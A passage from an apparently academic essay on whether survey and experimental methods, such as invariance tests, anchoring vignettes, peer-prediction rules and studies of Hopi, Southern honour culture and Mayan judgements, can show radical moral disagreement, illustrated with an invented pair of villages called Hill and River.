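The result can also depend on how strict the test is. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* tested a scale that measures the tendency to see good and evil as actual forces in the world. Exact tests gave only marginal support for partial metric invariance, whereas an approximate test supported partial scalar invariance for five statements. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) calls invariance its central assumption and warns that failures across countries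 are hard to observe. Failures between survey programmes are easier to find because most countries took part in more than one, and the results differed between programmes. Comparisons within a country, for example between graduates and school-leavers, depend less on the assumption because both groups answer the same questionnaire.

A failed test is also ambiguous. In *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, health professionals in California, urban France and urban China judged patients who misuse drugs or alcohol, and the questionnaire reached only configural invariance. The possible causes included differences in how people read the wording, whether they answered online or on paper, what pressure they felt to give a respectable answer, and their cultural beliefs about what is moral. A researcher who discards every statement that works differently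 across countries could therefore discard the moral differences she set out to study.

If a questionnaire passes, a difference in averages is better evidence for descriptive relativism than a difference in raw scores, but it is still only a finding about how much people value loyalty.

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, objected that researchers who rely on anchor questions chosen by experts have to explain how the experts know the questions are unbiased. They also cited the economist Amartya Sen's example of what can go wrong without a correction. People in Kerala live longer than people elsewhere in India, yet they report by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report very little. Anyone who took these reports at face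 value would conclude that Bihar was the healthier state.

They instead asked each respondent to rate invented people on the same scale as herself. For a survey on political influence, they wrote five short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, of people without clean drinking water. Alison has the most influence, because she and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems certain to win. Moses has the least, because he cannot vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Respondents rated how much say each person had in government, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and answered the same question about themselves.

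Two women may both say they have "some say" and mean different things by it. If one gives Moses, a vignette character who cannot vote, "no say at all", she places herself above him. If the other gives him "some say" too, she rates her own influence no higher than his. The researcher therefore compares the women by where they rank among the vignettes rather than by the words they chose.

The best-known result came from pilot surveys in China and Mexico. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents claimed more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although China had no free national elections. When King and colleagues placed respondents relative to the vignettes, the order reversed.

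The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that a person uses the scale the same way for herself as for the people in the vignettes. It would fail if she required more influence to rate herself as having "a lot of say" than to rate Alison that way. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents perceive the same level of influence in a given vignette, apart from random error. King and colleagues added that the thing being measured must have a coherent meaning in all the cultures.

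Researchers can partly test vignette equivalence by checking whether respondents rank the vignettes as intended. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for crossnational incomparability of survey measures* reanalysed several earlier surveys, including the one on political influence. In that survey, only about 35 percent of respondents gave an order consistent with the intended one, even when ties did not count as errors. For three vignettes about democracy in another survey, the figure was 86 percent. However, a correct order does not establish equivalence, because everyone in one country could see all five characters as slightly more powerful than people elsewhere do and still rank them correctly.

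For political influence, the assumption is reasonable because the vignettes describe facts. Moses cannot vote, whatever a respondent thinks about voting. In a moral version, people would rate the man with the bag along with several other acts, and the researcher would use the ratings of the other acts to correct for differences in how people use the scale. This requires assuming that people agree on how wrong each of the other acts is.

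The choice of reference act changes the correction. On average, Hill people gave the honest mistake a 2 and the theft a 6, while River people gave them a 4 and a 5. If the theft is the reference act, River people seem to mark 1 point too low. Correcting for this raises their score for the mistake to 5 and widens the gap with Hill from 2 points to 3. If the mistake is the reference act, River people seem to mark 2 points too high, and their corrected score for the theft falls to 3. Each correction treats the villages' difference over the reference act as a difference in how they use the scale.

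A relativist who thinks that theft is less serious by River's standard would reject the first correction, because it assumes that both villages judge theft by a common standard. A universalist need not accept it either, because believing that theft has one correct score doesn't commit her to believing that River people perceive it correctly.

Vignettes could still help if the researcher asked only about the facts of a case, such as how much the man knew, how careless he was and how much the stranger lost, and gave a few clear examples for comparison. Differences in how people use words such as "careless" would then be easier to correct for. The remaining difference would be in how much blame people attach to the same degree of carelessness, which universalists and relativists explain differently.

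### Calibrating on questions with known answers

Checking the thermometer in melting ice was an example of calibration. The same correction for people's answers would be

corrected answer = answer − average error on questions with known answers.

Managers of paid online labelling work do something similar with people. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, distinguish occasional slips, which a majority vote can remove, from consistent biases. For instance, a protective parent may rate every film more strictly than a teenager does. If the manager knows what the ratings should be, she can measure the parent's strictness and correct for it. A majority vote would not help if most workers were protective parents, and could make the bias worse.

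Even in labelling, the correct answer sometimes depends on a decision. Pradhan and colleagues give the example of asking whether an image contains a dog when it shows a wolf, a wax model or a toy. A company training a self-driving car cares about animals to avoid, while a shopping site may want the toys. In their procedure, workers look for ambiguous images, the person who ordered the work decides how to label them, and the decisions go into the instructions. This improved label accuracy in their experiments. But it works because that person has the authority to say what counts as a dog, and nobody has the same authority over what counts as morally wrong.

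A researcher could instead measure people's bias on factual questions and use it to correct their moral ratings. Suppose she asks people in River to rate, from 0 to 10, how common various mishaps are, and the village records show that their ratings are 1 point too high on average. Subtracting 1 point from their moral ratings would give 3 for the mistake and 4 for the theft.

Whether the subtraction is justified depends on why River people's estimates were too high. If they mark high on every scale, the same habit probably affects their moral ratings. If instead they overestimate how often mishaps happen because they have had a bad year, there is no reason to take exactly 1 point off their judgement of the man with the bag. The bad year might have made them harsher towards thieves and more forgiving of honest mistakes.

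The researcher could test some of this by checking whether the error on half of the factual questions predicts the error on the other half, or whether the error on questions about mishaps predicts the error on questions about prices. If the same error turned up on every factual topic, it would be more plausible that the error also affects moral answers. She could not test that in the same way, because she has no moral answers that she knows to be correct.

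She might use moral questions that seem beyond dispute, such as whether slavery is wrong. Some relativists could accept this, since they may think every acceptable morality condemns slavery. But people in both villages would probably give such questions the most extreme score on the scale, which leaves little error to measure. The villages disagree about cases nearer the middle, where communities can weigh intention and loss differently even if they agree completely about slavery.

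### Biases recognised by their cause

A researcher can recognise some errors without knowing the correct answer. Suppose she asks a random half of River's people about the honest mistake first and the other half about the theft first. If the first half rates the mistake 3.5 on average and the second half rates it 4.5, the order of the questions has changed the average by a point. The man did the same thing in both versions of the form, so the two averages cannot both be correct by one standard. A universalist and a relativist can agree on this, because neither thinks that the order of the questions affects how wrong an act is.

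The experiment does not show which average is closer to the truth. Taking the midpoint, 4, assumes that the two orders shift people's judgments equally far in opposite directions. Perhaps people judge the mistake accurately when they see it alone and become too suspicious after reading about a thief. Or the theft might just as well remind them how much a lost bag matters.

Self-interest is harder to classify. Suppose River's shopkeepers, who often lose goods, blame the man more than its porters do, who often pick up the wrong bag. Each group's answer suits its own interests. If morality requires people to judge as though they did not know which side they were on, both groups have reason to distrust their answers. But the shopkeepers may know better what a loss costs, and the porters may know better how easy it is to confuse two bags. So a link between people's jobs and their verdicts does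 not by itself show that self-interest has distorted those verdicts.

Loyalty is even harder to classify. A mother who judges her own son leniently may be biased in his favour, or she may be giving him the loyalty that a mother owes. Calling her leniency a distortion assumes that morality requires her to be impartial, which a defender of family duties would deny. More generally, an experiment can show that loyalty, disgust or religious teaching changes people's answers. Whether the change makes the answers worse depends on what people should take into account under the valid standard, which is part of the dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann made a similar point about dividing behaviour into goals and faults.

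The objection is weaker if people reject the influence once they learn of it. Most people who learned that the order of the questions had moved their answer by a point would probably not defend the order as a good reason. Someone who learned that she had been lenient because the man resembled her brother might also withdraw her answer. Her reaction would be evidence that the influence was a bias by her own standard, which makes sense under either hypothesis. People's reactions are less useful when they stand by the influence. The mother may say that of course she was lenient with her son, and a universalist who believes in strict impartiality will reply that the mother is endorsing her own bias.

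Removing the influences that everyone disowns would narrow some of the gaps between communities. For example, if the order of the questions had caused half a point of the 2-point gap over the mistake, a gap of 1.5 points would remain. That remaining gap might reflect a different valid standard, but it might also come from an influence that nobody has noticed or one that people in River endorse.

### Forecasting other people's answers

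In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) studied ways to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. In their methods, each person gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. The simplest rule, from an earlier paper of theirs, is to select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

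One of their test questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Apart from the first two probabilities, which McCoy and Prelec use in an abstract example, the numbers below are invented for illustration. Each person has a hunch about the answer. If Philadelphia were the capital, 80 percent of people would have a hunch that it is. It is not, but 70 percent still have that hunch because the city is large and famous. Everybody knows both percentages but not which one applies, and initially considers the two possibilities equally likely.

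1. Someone with a "yes" hunch calculates the probability that Philadelphia is the capital as 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.53, so she answers "yes".
2. Someone with a "no" hunch calculates 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, so she answers "no".
3. As a result, 70 percent of people answer "yes", and the majority is wrong.
4. The people who answered "yes" expect a "yes" share of 0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 70, or about 75.3 percent. Those who answered "no" expect 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74 percent.
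5. The average forecast is 74.9 percent for "yes" and 25.1 percent for "no". The actual shares are 70 and 30 percent, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it.

If Philadelphia had been the capital, 80 percent would have answered "yes", more than the average forecast of about 75 percent, so the rule would have selected "yes".

McCoy and Prelec tested a statistical model based on the same idea on 490 questions from seven studies. Students judged state capitals, art professionals and students judged the prices of artworks, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and people recruited online answered trivia questions. Applied to each question separately, the model made 27 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The surprisingly popular rule performed about as well as the model. Without the forecasts, the model gave almost the same results as counting votes.

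The researchers could calculate these scores because they could look up the capitals and the asking prices, and doctors had taken biopsies of the lesions. The people who judged the artworks also said how much they liked them, but McCoy and Prelec left those answers out of the analysis. A minority may know an artwork's asking price better than the majority does, but it is hard to see what a minority could know better about whether everyone likes it.

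The rule therefore requires a fact that people's hunches are about, and each hunch must be more common when the matching answer is true than when it is false. For the man with the bag, a hunch that he is innocent must be more common if he is innocent than if he is to blame. A universalist who thinks moral intuition is a guide to moral truth would accept this, but one who thinks custom produces most intuitions might not, since River's grandparents would have taught the same lesson either way. The rule also assumes that people share knowledge of how hunches would be distributed in each case. McCoy and Prelec acknowledge that this is not entirely realistic even for factual questions.

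An answer can also be surprisingly popular because one group doesn't know what another thinks. Suppose a survey includes equal numbers from both villages, and 90 percent of Hill people and 50 percent of River people say the man is not to blame, which is 70 percent overall. River people often trade in Hill, so they correctly forecast 70 percent. Hill people never visit River and assume everyone thinks as they do, so they forecast 90 percent. The average forecast is 80 percent, which makes "to blame" surprisingly popular, at 30 percent against a forecast of 20. If instead Hill people knew River well and forecast 70 percent, while River people knew only their own village and forecast 50 percent, the average forecast would be 60 percent. The rule would then select "not to blame", even though everyone's opinion of the man was the same.

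Running the rule separately in each village would avoid that problem, but it would select an answer in each village even if there were no fact for the hunches to be about. If the two answers differed, the villages could again have two different valid standards, or at least one answer could be mistaken.

### Which assumptions can be checked

Researchers can check more of some assumptions than others without taking a side on what is morally correct. The table lists the assumptions from easiest to hardest to check.

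| Assumption | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the questions has no bearing on the right answer | Randomise the order and measure its effect | Which order gives the better answers |
| People in both groups understand the words and the facts alike | Translate back, interview respondents, see how they rank factual vignettes | Misunderstandings that affect every question equally |
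| A bias on factual questions carries over to moral ones | See whether it carries over from one factual topic to another | The step from factual to moral questions |
| Self-interest or loyalty distorts moral judgement | Measure its influence and ask people whether they disown it | Whether an influence that people endorse is a distortion |
| Certain moral answers are correct for everyone who responds | See whether both sides accept them in advance | Most of the cases that divide communities |
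| Moral hunches are more common when they are true | None without moral answers already known to be correct | The whole assumption |

The exact order is debatable in the middle. Someone who trusts people's judgement of their own motives might move self-interest up a row.

With only the first two assumptions, a researcher could establish that Hill and River disagree about the man himself and not about a word or the layout of a form. To call River's harsher verdict a bias, she would also need something like the later assumptions. A relativist could reasonably refuse to grant those, and so could a universalist who thinks River is right.

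## Whether disagreement survives when facts and reasoning are equalised

Anchors, vignettes and calibration all try to correct people's answers after they have been collected. A researcher could instead give people the relevant facts and time to reflect before they answer. If River people judge an act leniently because they believe something false or have never thought it through, this should bring their answers closer to Hill's. If the difference stays the same, it is less likely to be due to ignorance or haste.

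How much of the existing moral disagreement is radical, and so would survive full information and faultless reasoning, is essentially an empirical question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on moral disagreement. Those who expect a good deal of it to be radical contrast ethics with science, where disputes tend to fade once people have better evidence and less bias. Those who expect little point to shortcomings like these:

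- **Ignorance of fact.** People may differ over the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects.
- **Self-interest.** A person may resist a moral view because it would make her own conduct wrong.
- **Prejudice and lack of imagination.** She may not picture what an act is like for the people it harms.
- **Too little reflection.** She may never have checked whether her moral beliefs fit together.

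Derek Parfit thought that a lack of reflection could affect whole societies. People have reasoned about morality independently of religion for a relatively short time, so he thought it too early to conclude that they will never agree.

### A gap that shrinks and then stops

Suppose people in Hill and River rate how wrong it is, from 0 to 10, to keep a bag found in the market without looking for its owner. Many River people believe that the market warden repays anyone who loses a bag. Many Hill people believe that most lost bags contain a family's savings. The market's records show that both beliefs are false.

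A researcher picks a random half of the people in each village and shows them the records. She then asks them to compare their scores with the scores they gave to similar acts, and to answer objections from the other village.

| Stage | Hill | River | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| After seeing the records | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| After comparing cases and answering objections | 6.7 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
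| Six months later, in private | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

The other half of each village reads about something unrelated, and the gap between those halves is still 3.0 at the end. Without this comparison, the researcher could not rule out that some event in the market had changed everyone's mind.

The original gap has three possible parts. Write Δθ for the difference between the valid standards, which is zero if universalism is true. Write Δc for the effect of the shortcomings that the researcher corrected, and Δu for the effect of those she did not. Assuming that her materials introduced no new bias,

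Δθ + Δc + Δu = 3.0 before the corrections, and Δθ + Δu = 1.2 after them.

The experiment therefore identifies Δc as 1.8, and both sides can agree that error caused this part of the gap. A universalist will set Δθ to zero and attribute the remaining 1.2 points to shortcomings that the researcher missed, such as a childhood lesson that an afternoon's reading can't undo. A relativist can set Δu to zero and attribute all 1.2 points to a difference between two valid standards. Any other values of Δθ and Δu that add up to 1.2 fit the data equally well.

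Correcting false beliefs can also increase disagreement. If River people had wrongly believed that losing a bag always ruins its owner, they might have been as harsh as Hill people until they saw the records. A researcher who corrects people only on questions where they disagree would miss disagreements that false beliefs had hidden.

### Whether people are judging the same situation

In *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that many apparent moral disagreements are not real disagreements. He thought people judge an act by what it means in their situation, and the same outward act can mean different things in different societies. In one of his examples, a lender who charges interest to people borrowing because they are hungry profits from their need, while one who charges interest on a loan to start a business takes a share of a gain that his money helped to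 produce. A society that condemns interest in the first case and one that allows it in the second could accept the same principle.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar seemed to ignore intentions when they talked about incest. They said that catastrophe would follow even if the couple did not know they were related, that innocent people would suffer, and that the whole community had to repair the damage. But the same people clearly understood how intentions matter for other wrongs, and even for incest. Astuti and Bloch concluded that these people were considering both who deserved blame and a more troubling question about society itself. A researcher whose survey asked only how bad the incest was might mistake an answer to the second question for an answer to the first.

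Duncker's argument cannot be tested if an act's "meaning" includes how much the act matters morally. Suppose Hill and River people agree on every fact about the lost bag, but losing it seems worse to Hill people. Someone could say that the act has a different meaning in Hill, but on that definition this only restates the moral disagreement. Testing the argument requires facts that people can agree on before they judge the act.

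### Brandt's study of the Hopi

The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest to look for a moral difference that no factual belief could explain, and published his study in 1954. Doris and Stich (2005) explain in *As a Matter of Fact* that he did his own fieldwork because existing reports rarely showed how much of a moral disagreement came from religious or other factual beliefs.

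Brandt's best-known example concerns animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt expected many white Americans to object, so he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. His informants did not think that animals were unable to feel pain or would be rewarded in an afterlife for their suffering. If anything, the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude, although he warned that fieldwork was too uncertain to justify much confidence.

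The result mattered for Brandt's theory of ethics. He held that a moral judgement is justified for a person if it fits the attitudes she would have when impartial, fully informed and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and not in an abnormal state such as exhaustion or depression. If everyone's attitudes would agree under those conditions, the same judgements would be justified for everyone. If not, incompatible judgements could be justified for different people, which is a form of relativism.

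Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that no fieldwork can show that two groups' factual beliefs match completely. Brandt asked about pain and the afterlife, but he could not ask about every belief that might be relevant. A Hopi parent might have thought, for example, that birds forget pain quickly. Brandt's requirement of vivid awareness is even harder to check, since a person can agree that birds feel pain without picturing it.

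The objection rules out proof, but an unsuccessful search can still be evidence that no factual belief explains the difference. Suppose Brandt started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that such a belief existed, and an 80 percent chance that his questions would uncover it if it did. After finding none, he should lower the 50 percent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent. If he thought his questions had only a 50 percent chance of uncovering it, he should lower it to about 33 percent.

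Moody-Adams also stressed that cultures are not unified groups with clear boundaries. The remark that nobody objected is weak evidence about what every Hopi person thought. But a radical disagreement could be between two individuals rather than whole cultures.

### Insults in the American North and South

Doris and Stich argued that newer psychological research supported Brandt's conclusion. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared white, non-Hispanic men from the northern and southern United States. They proposed that the South retains a culture of honour, in which an insulted man must respond, with violence if necessary. Many early settlers there came from herding regions of Britain. Livestock are easy to steal, so herders with no police nearby had reason to want a reputation for being dangerous.

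In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. They were also more likely to think that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man".

In a field experiment, the researchers wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a hard-working 27-year-old looking for a job. In one version of the letter, he had been convicted of manslaughter for killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other version, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. The researchers assessed 112 replies. Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the man who had killed, but the two regions did not differ in their responses to the thief, so southerners were not simply kinder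 to anyone with a criminal record.

In a laboratory experiment, an assistant bumped into white male students at the University of Michigan and called each of them an "asshole". The researchers measured hormones in the students' saliva before and after the insult. Cortisol, which is associated with stress, rose by 79 percent in southerners and 33 percent in northerners, and testosterone rose by 12 and 6 percent respectively. These increases show how strongly the men reacted, but a man may be furious and still believe that hitting someone would be wrong.

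Doris and Stich argued that the usual shortcomings could not explain the regional difference. Southern employers sympathised with a stranger from Michigan, so they were not making an exception for themselves or their friends. People in the two regions also did not seem to disagree about the facts. Both groups would accept that the applicant's rival had humiliated him and that "asshole" is an insult. Since northerners and southerners share a language and much else, Doris and Stich thought that peoples with less in common would be even less likely to agree under ideal conditions.

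However, people can agree that a remark is an insult and still disagree about what will happen if nobody answers it. A southerner may believe that a man who ignores an insult will be attacked again, while a northerner may believe that the matter will end there. This is the kind of factual disagreement one would expect if the culture began among herders who needed to deter thieves. Researchers could test this by describing a case in which walking away carries no further risk and checking whether the regional difference shrinks.

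Other critics questioned whether the studies had measured a moral disagreement. Fitzpatrick (2014) reports in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* that Leiter, as well as Fraser and Hauser, suggested that southerners might only be more willing to forgive violence, or might differ from northerners in how permissible they think it is. An employer can think the applicant did something terrible and still wish him luck. The survey is less open to this objection than the letters, because it asked directly whether violence was justified.

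### Answers that people have not thought through

Fitzpatrick's own reply is that the studies recorded gut reactions. He relied on a psychological model that Stich himself had developed with Chandra Sripada. In this model, people unconsciously absorb the norms of those around them and apply them automatically, often with strong emotion. They can also reason slowly and consciously about morality, but rarely do.

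Many moral realists think that people discover moral facts through reflective equilibrium. A person begins with moral judgements that she holds calmly and steadily, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she is less committed to, also considering her other beliefs and rival moral theories. The answers in Nisbett and Cohen's studies were at best starting points for this process. Fitzpatrick concluded that disagreement between those answers is little evidence of whether people would agree after completing the process.

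He made the same reply about a study by Peng and colleagues, which compared American students of European descent with Chinese students. In the study's story, there has been a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities do not know who did it, but rioters will kill many people unless someone is punished immediately, so the authorities frame an innocent man. The Americans tended to say that framing him was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for his punishment.

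The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant differences between the two groups' answers. Because everyone read the same story, this comes closer to equalising the facts than Brandt's interviews could. But students may not have believed everything in the story, and a student who doubted that the authorities could keep the secret would be judging a riskier plan. Fitzpatrick added that both groups seemed to value individual liberty and peace in the community, but disagreed about how to weigh them.

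His reply shows that the evidence is incomplete, but it gives no reason to expect reflection to produce agreement. Suppose a southerner's firmest moral belief is that a man must defend his good name, and a northerner's is that only physical danger justifies violence. If each revises his less firm beliefs, both could become consistent and still disagree about the fight in the bar.

Leiter therefore considers philosophers better evidence than ordinary people. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, and followers of Kant have studied one another's arguments for generations without agreeing. But it is hard to check whether any of them has applied the method of reflective equilibrium competently. Descriptions of the method are vague, and philosophers also disagree about whether to use it.

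### Omissions and intentions

Fraser and Hauser thought that a study of a Mayan community was stronger evidence of radical disagreement than the studies of honour. In *Mayan Morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) presented moral dilemmas to people in a rural farming community in Mexico, in their own language, Tseltal. The villagers judged it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, as people in industrial societies do. But they did not share those people's judgement that causing harm by acting is worse than allowing the same harm by doing nothing. A less rural and more educated Mayan group did make that distinction.

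Abarbanell and Hauser also tested explanations other than moral disagreement. The rural participants understood the dilemmas, could use the rating scale, and judged that actions caused harm more than omissions did. They recognised the difference between acting and not acting but did not treat it as morally important. These checks rule out some misunderstandings that Brandt's interviews could not. Fitzpatrick thinks his reply applies here too, because the villagers may not have reflected on their answers.

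Even if the difference came from a shortcoming, it would not be obvious which group had it. The less rural group had more education, which might suggest that the villagers had overlooked something. But psychologists often call the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions "omission bias", and many utilitarians would agree that it is a mistake. Other philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

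Barrett and colleagues found that the weight people gave to intentions varied across ten societies. The stories they used described what the person intended, so ignorance of that fact should not explain the variation. However, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) points out that people everywhere judge some matters only by actions and outcomes. For example, a driver may owe a parking fine whether or not she saw the sign. The ten societies might therefore differ over which matters to judge this way, rather than over whether intentions ever count.

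McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, tested whether they could change how much weight people give to intentions. They worked on Yasawa Island in Fiji, one of the places Barrett and colleagues had studied, where people customarily avoid speculating about what is in others' minds. Yasawans normally judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. After the researchers led them to focus on thoughts, they judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents.

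Part of the difference between societies may therefore depend on what people pay attention to. A universalist might say that the Yasawans overlooked something important until the researchers pointed it out. A relativist might reply that Yasawans have good reasons not to guess at one another's thoughts, and that the researchers led them away from a standard that was valid for them.

### Experiments with arguments

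In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) asked people to respond to moral arguments. They showed online participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia 12 scenarios about sacrificing one person to benefit others. Participants saw each scenario in two forms, a week apart. In one form, the person's death was the means of saving the others, and in the other it was a foreseeable side effect. The researchers analysed the answers of the 787 people who took part in both weeks.

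Participants then saw pairs of fictional people who had given opposite answers and criticised each other. Participants said whether they found each criticism compelling and chose whose work should be approved. Approval on that website normally determines whether someone gets paid. One pair disagreed about whether helping others at some personal sacrifice was a duty or only a good thing to do. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer used a statistical model to sort participants by these responses.

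| Class | Share of participants | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 54.1% | Rejected the sacrifice in both forms |
| Utilitarianism | 21.7% | Accepted it in both forms |
| Altruism | 13.7% | Leaned neither way, but thought that helping others was a duty |
| Double effect | 10.4% | Accepted it only when the death was a side effect |

Participants had all read the same facts and heard a criticism of each side, but they still did not converge on a single view. Their disagreement is therefore less likely to have existed only because they had never encountered the other side's case. But the researchers did not measure how the criticisms changed anyone's views, and a participant who had just judged 12 scenarios may have defended her earlier answers. The number of classes is also uncertain, because the researchers compared only models with two, three and four classes.

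In another dilemma, participants could save five people by sacrificing either a stranger or themselves. The utilitarian class showed one of the strongest preferences for sacrificing the stranger, while the altruism class preferred to sacrifice themselves. If only the number of deaths matters, the two choices are equally good, so some members of the utilitarian class may still have chosen out of self-interest, a familiar shortcoming.

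In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) measured the effect of an argument. They assigned 1,143 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity. In the meat group, the share of larger campus food purchases that contained meat also fell from 52 to 45 percent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 percent.

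The lesson changed students' minds but did not bring them closer to agreement. The probability that two randomly chosen students would give different answers was 41 percent without the lesson (2 × 0.29 × 0.71) and 49 percent with it (2 × 0.43 × 0.57). With further discussion, the students might have agreed on either side or remained split. The researchers could not tell which part of the lesson had changed students' answers. Because the lesson covered only one side of some questions, it may have pushed students in one direction rather than corrected them.

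### What counts as a shortcoming

A researcher who wants to remove every shortcoming has to know what counts as one, and philosophers disagree about this, including about whether emotion does. Joshua Greene has argued from brain-imaging studies that people who accept sacrificing one person to save several do so through deliberate reasoning, while people who refuse are rationalising an emotional reaction. If he is right, most of Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's participants may need to reflect more. However, patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion, who lack normal guilt and empathy, are especially willing to accept such sacrifices. Some philosophers think emotions help people notice what matters morally, so they would attribute the shortcoming to these patients rather than to people who refuse.

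An experimenter who adds "too much emotion" to the list may therefore remove part of what one side considers good judgement. A similar problem arose with biases that researchers identify by their causes, such as loyalty to a son.

It is also hard to decide how ideal the conditions should be. No experiment can reproduce conditions in which people know every relevant fact and never make a mistake. If the conditions require only a few hours of reading and discussion, disagreement will often survive, but realists can say that people needed more time. Fitzpatrick accepts that this is a difficulty for realists, who need conditions that people could actually meet. Doris and his colleagues do not claim to have observed ideal conditions, but they argue that if enough actual disagreements resist the usual explanations, we can reasonably expect some to persist under better conditions.

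### When agreement comes from social pressure

A shrinking gap may not be due to better reasoning. Suppose 12 people discuss the lost bag, nine from Hill and three from River, and each moves towards the group's average to avoid an argument. With the original scores of 7.5 for Hill and 4.5 for River, they all end up at 6.75. A group of nine River people and three Hill people ends up at 5.25. The gap between the villages disappears within each group, but the two groups agree on different answers.

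Researchers can look for this effect by varying which village is in the majority. If the arguments themselves persuade people, groups with the same information should reach similar scores whichever village has more members. The larger side may also raise more arguments, so researchers would need to give every group the same written arguments. Asking people again in private, months later, would help show whether they had really changed their minds.

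Pressure from authority could have a similar effect. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports substantial evidence that people condemn wrongdoing less when it happened far away or long ago, or when local authorities consider it acceptable. If a respected elder leads the discussion in River, people may change their answers because of what she accepts, without hearing a new fact or a better argument.

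The same difficulty affects claims about history. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, so fully rational people could be expected to resolve today's disputes too. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines this claim about the past. Even if societies have come to agree on many questions, they may have done so through conquest, trade or imitation as well as argument. Past agreement supports Smith's prediction only to the extent that people reached it by reasoning, and that extent is hard to determine.

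## What agreement and disagreement imply about moral truth

Suppose researchers gave everyone in Hill and River the same facts, years to reflect and complete privacy. If the villages still gave different scores to keeping a lost bag, that would be good evidence for descriptive relativism. If their scores became identical, that would be evidence against it, at least for lost bags. Neither result would settle whether one moral standard is valid or several are. Answering that from the scores requires a bridging premise, which is a non-statistical premise that links a pattern of agreement or disagreement to a claim about moral truth.

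### Why neither result is a proof

The fact that the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we condemn it does not show that there is no objective truth about slavery, although people sometimes argue that it does. Enoch (2008) points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that the Greeks may simply have been wrong. The argument would be valid with the added premise that neither side was mistaken, but hardly anyone would accept that premise without already rejecting objective moral truth.

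Enoch defends a strong form of moral realism, on which some moral truths are perfectly objective and do not reduce to facts about nature. Such truths would hold for everyone, so his defence also supports one version of universalism. However, he claims objectivity only for some moral truths and accepts that other values may exist only within a particular culture.

Radical disagreement, which would survive full information and faultless reasoning, looks more threatening to the idea of a single moral truth. Enoch replies that the threat depends on what counts as faultless. If faultlessness requires only consistency, faultless people can also disagree about physics, since many crazy theories are consistent, yet nobody concludes that physics has no truths. If getting a moral question wrong is itself a fault, a faultless disagreement would show that there is no single truth, but a realist will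 deny that one is possible.

Agreement proves no more than disagreement does, since people can share a mistake and separate valid standards can coincide.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

Most philosophers who argue from disagreement therefore treat it as evidence to be explained. The best-known such argument is the "argument from relativity" in J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie, an error theorist, denied that objective values exist.

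Mackie conceded that moral disagreement alone shows little, because scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from too little evidence, while Mackie thought people disagree about morality because they live differently. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He found it easier to believe that moral codes reflect ways of life than that they are all perceptions of the same objective values, most of them badly distorted.

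The entry on moral disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. If people in Hill approve of monogamy because they grew up in monogamous households, monogamy may still be right, wrong or neither. The entry separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- The best explanation of moral variation entails that there are no moral facts.
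- The best explanation of moral variation does not entail that there are moral facts.

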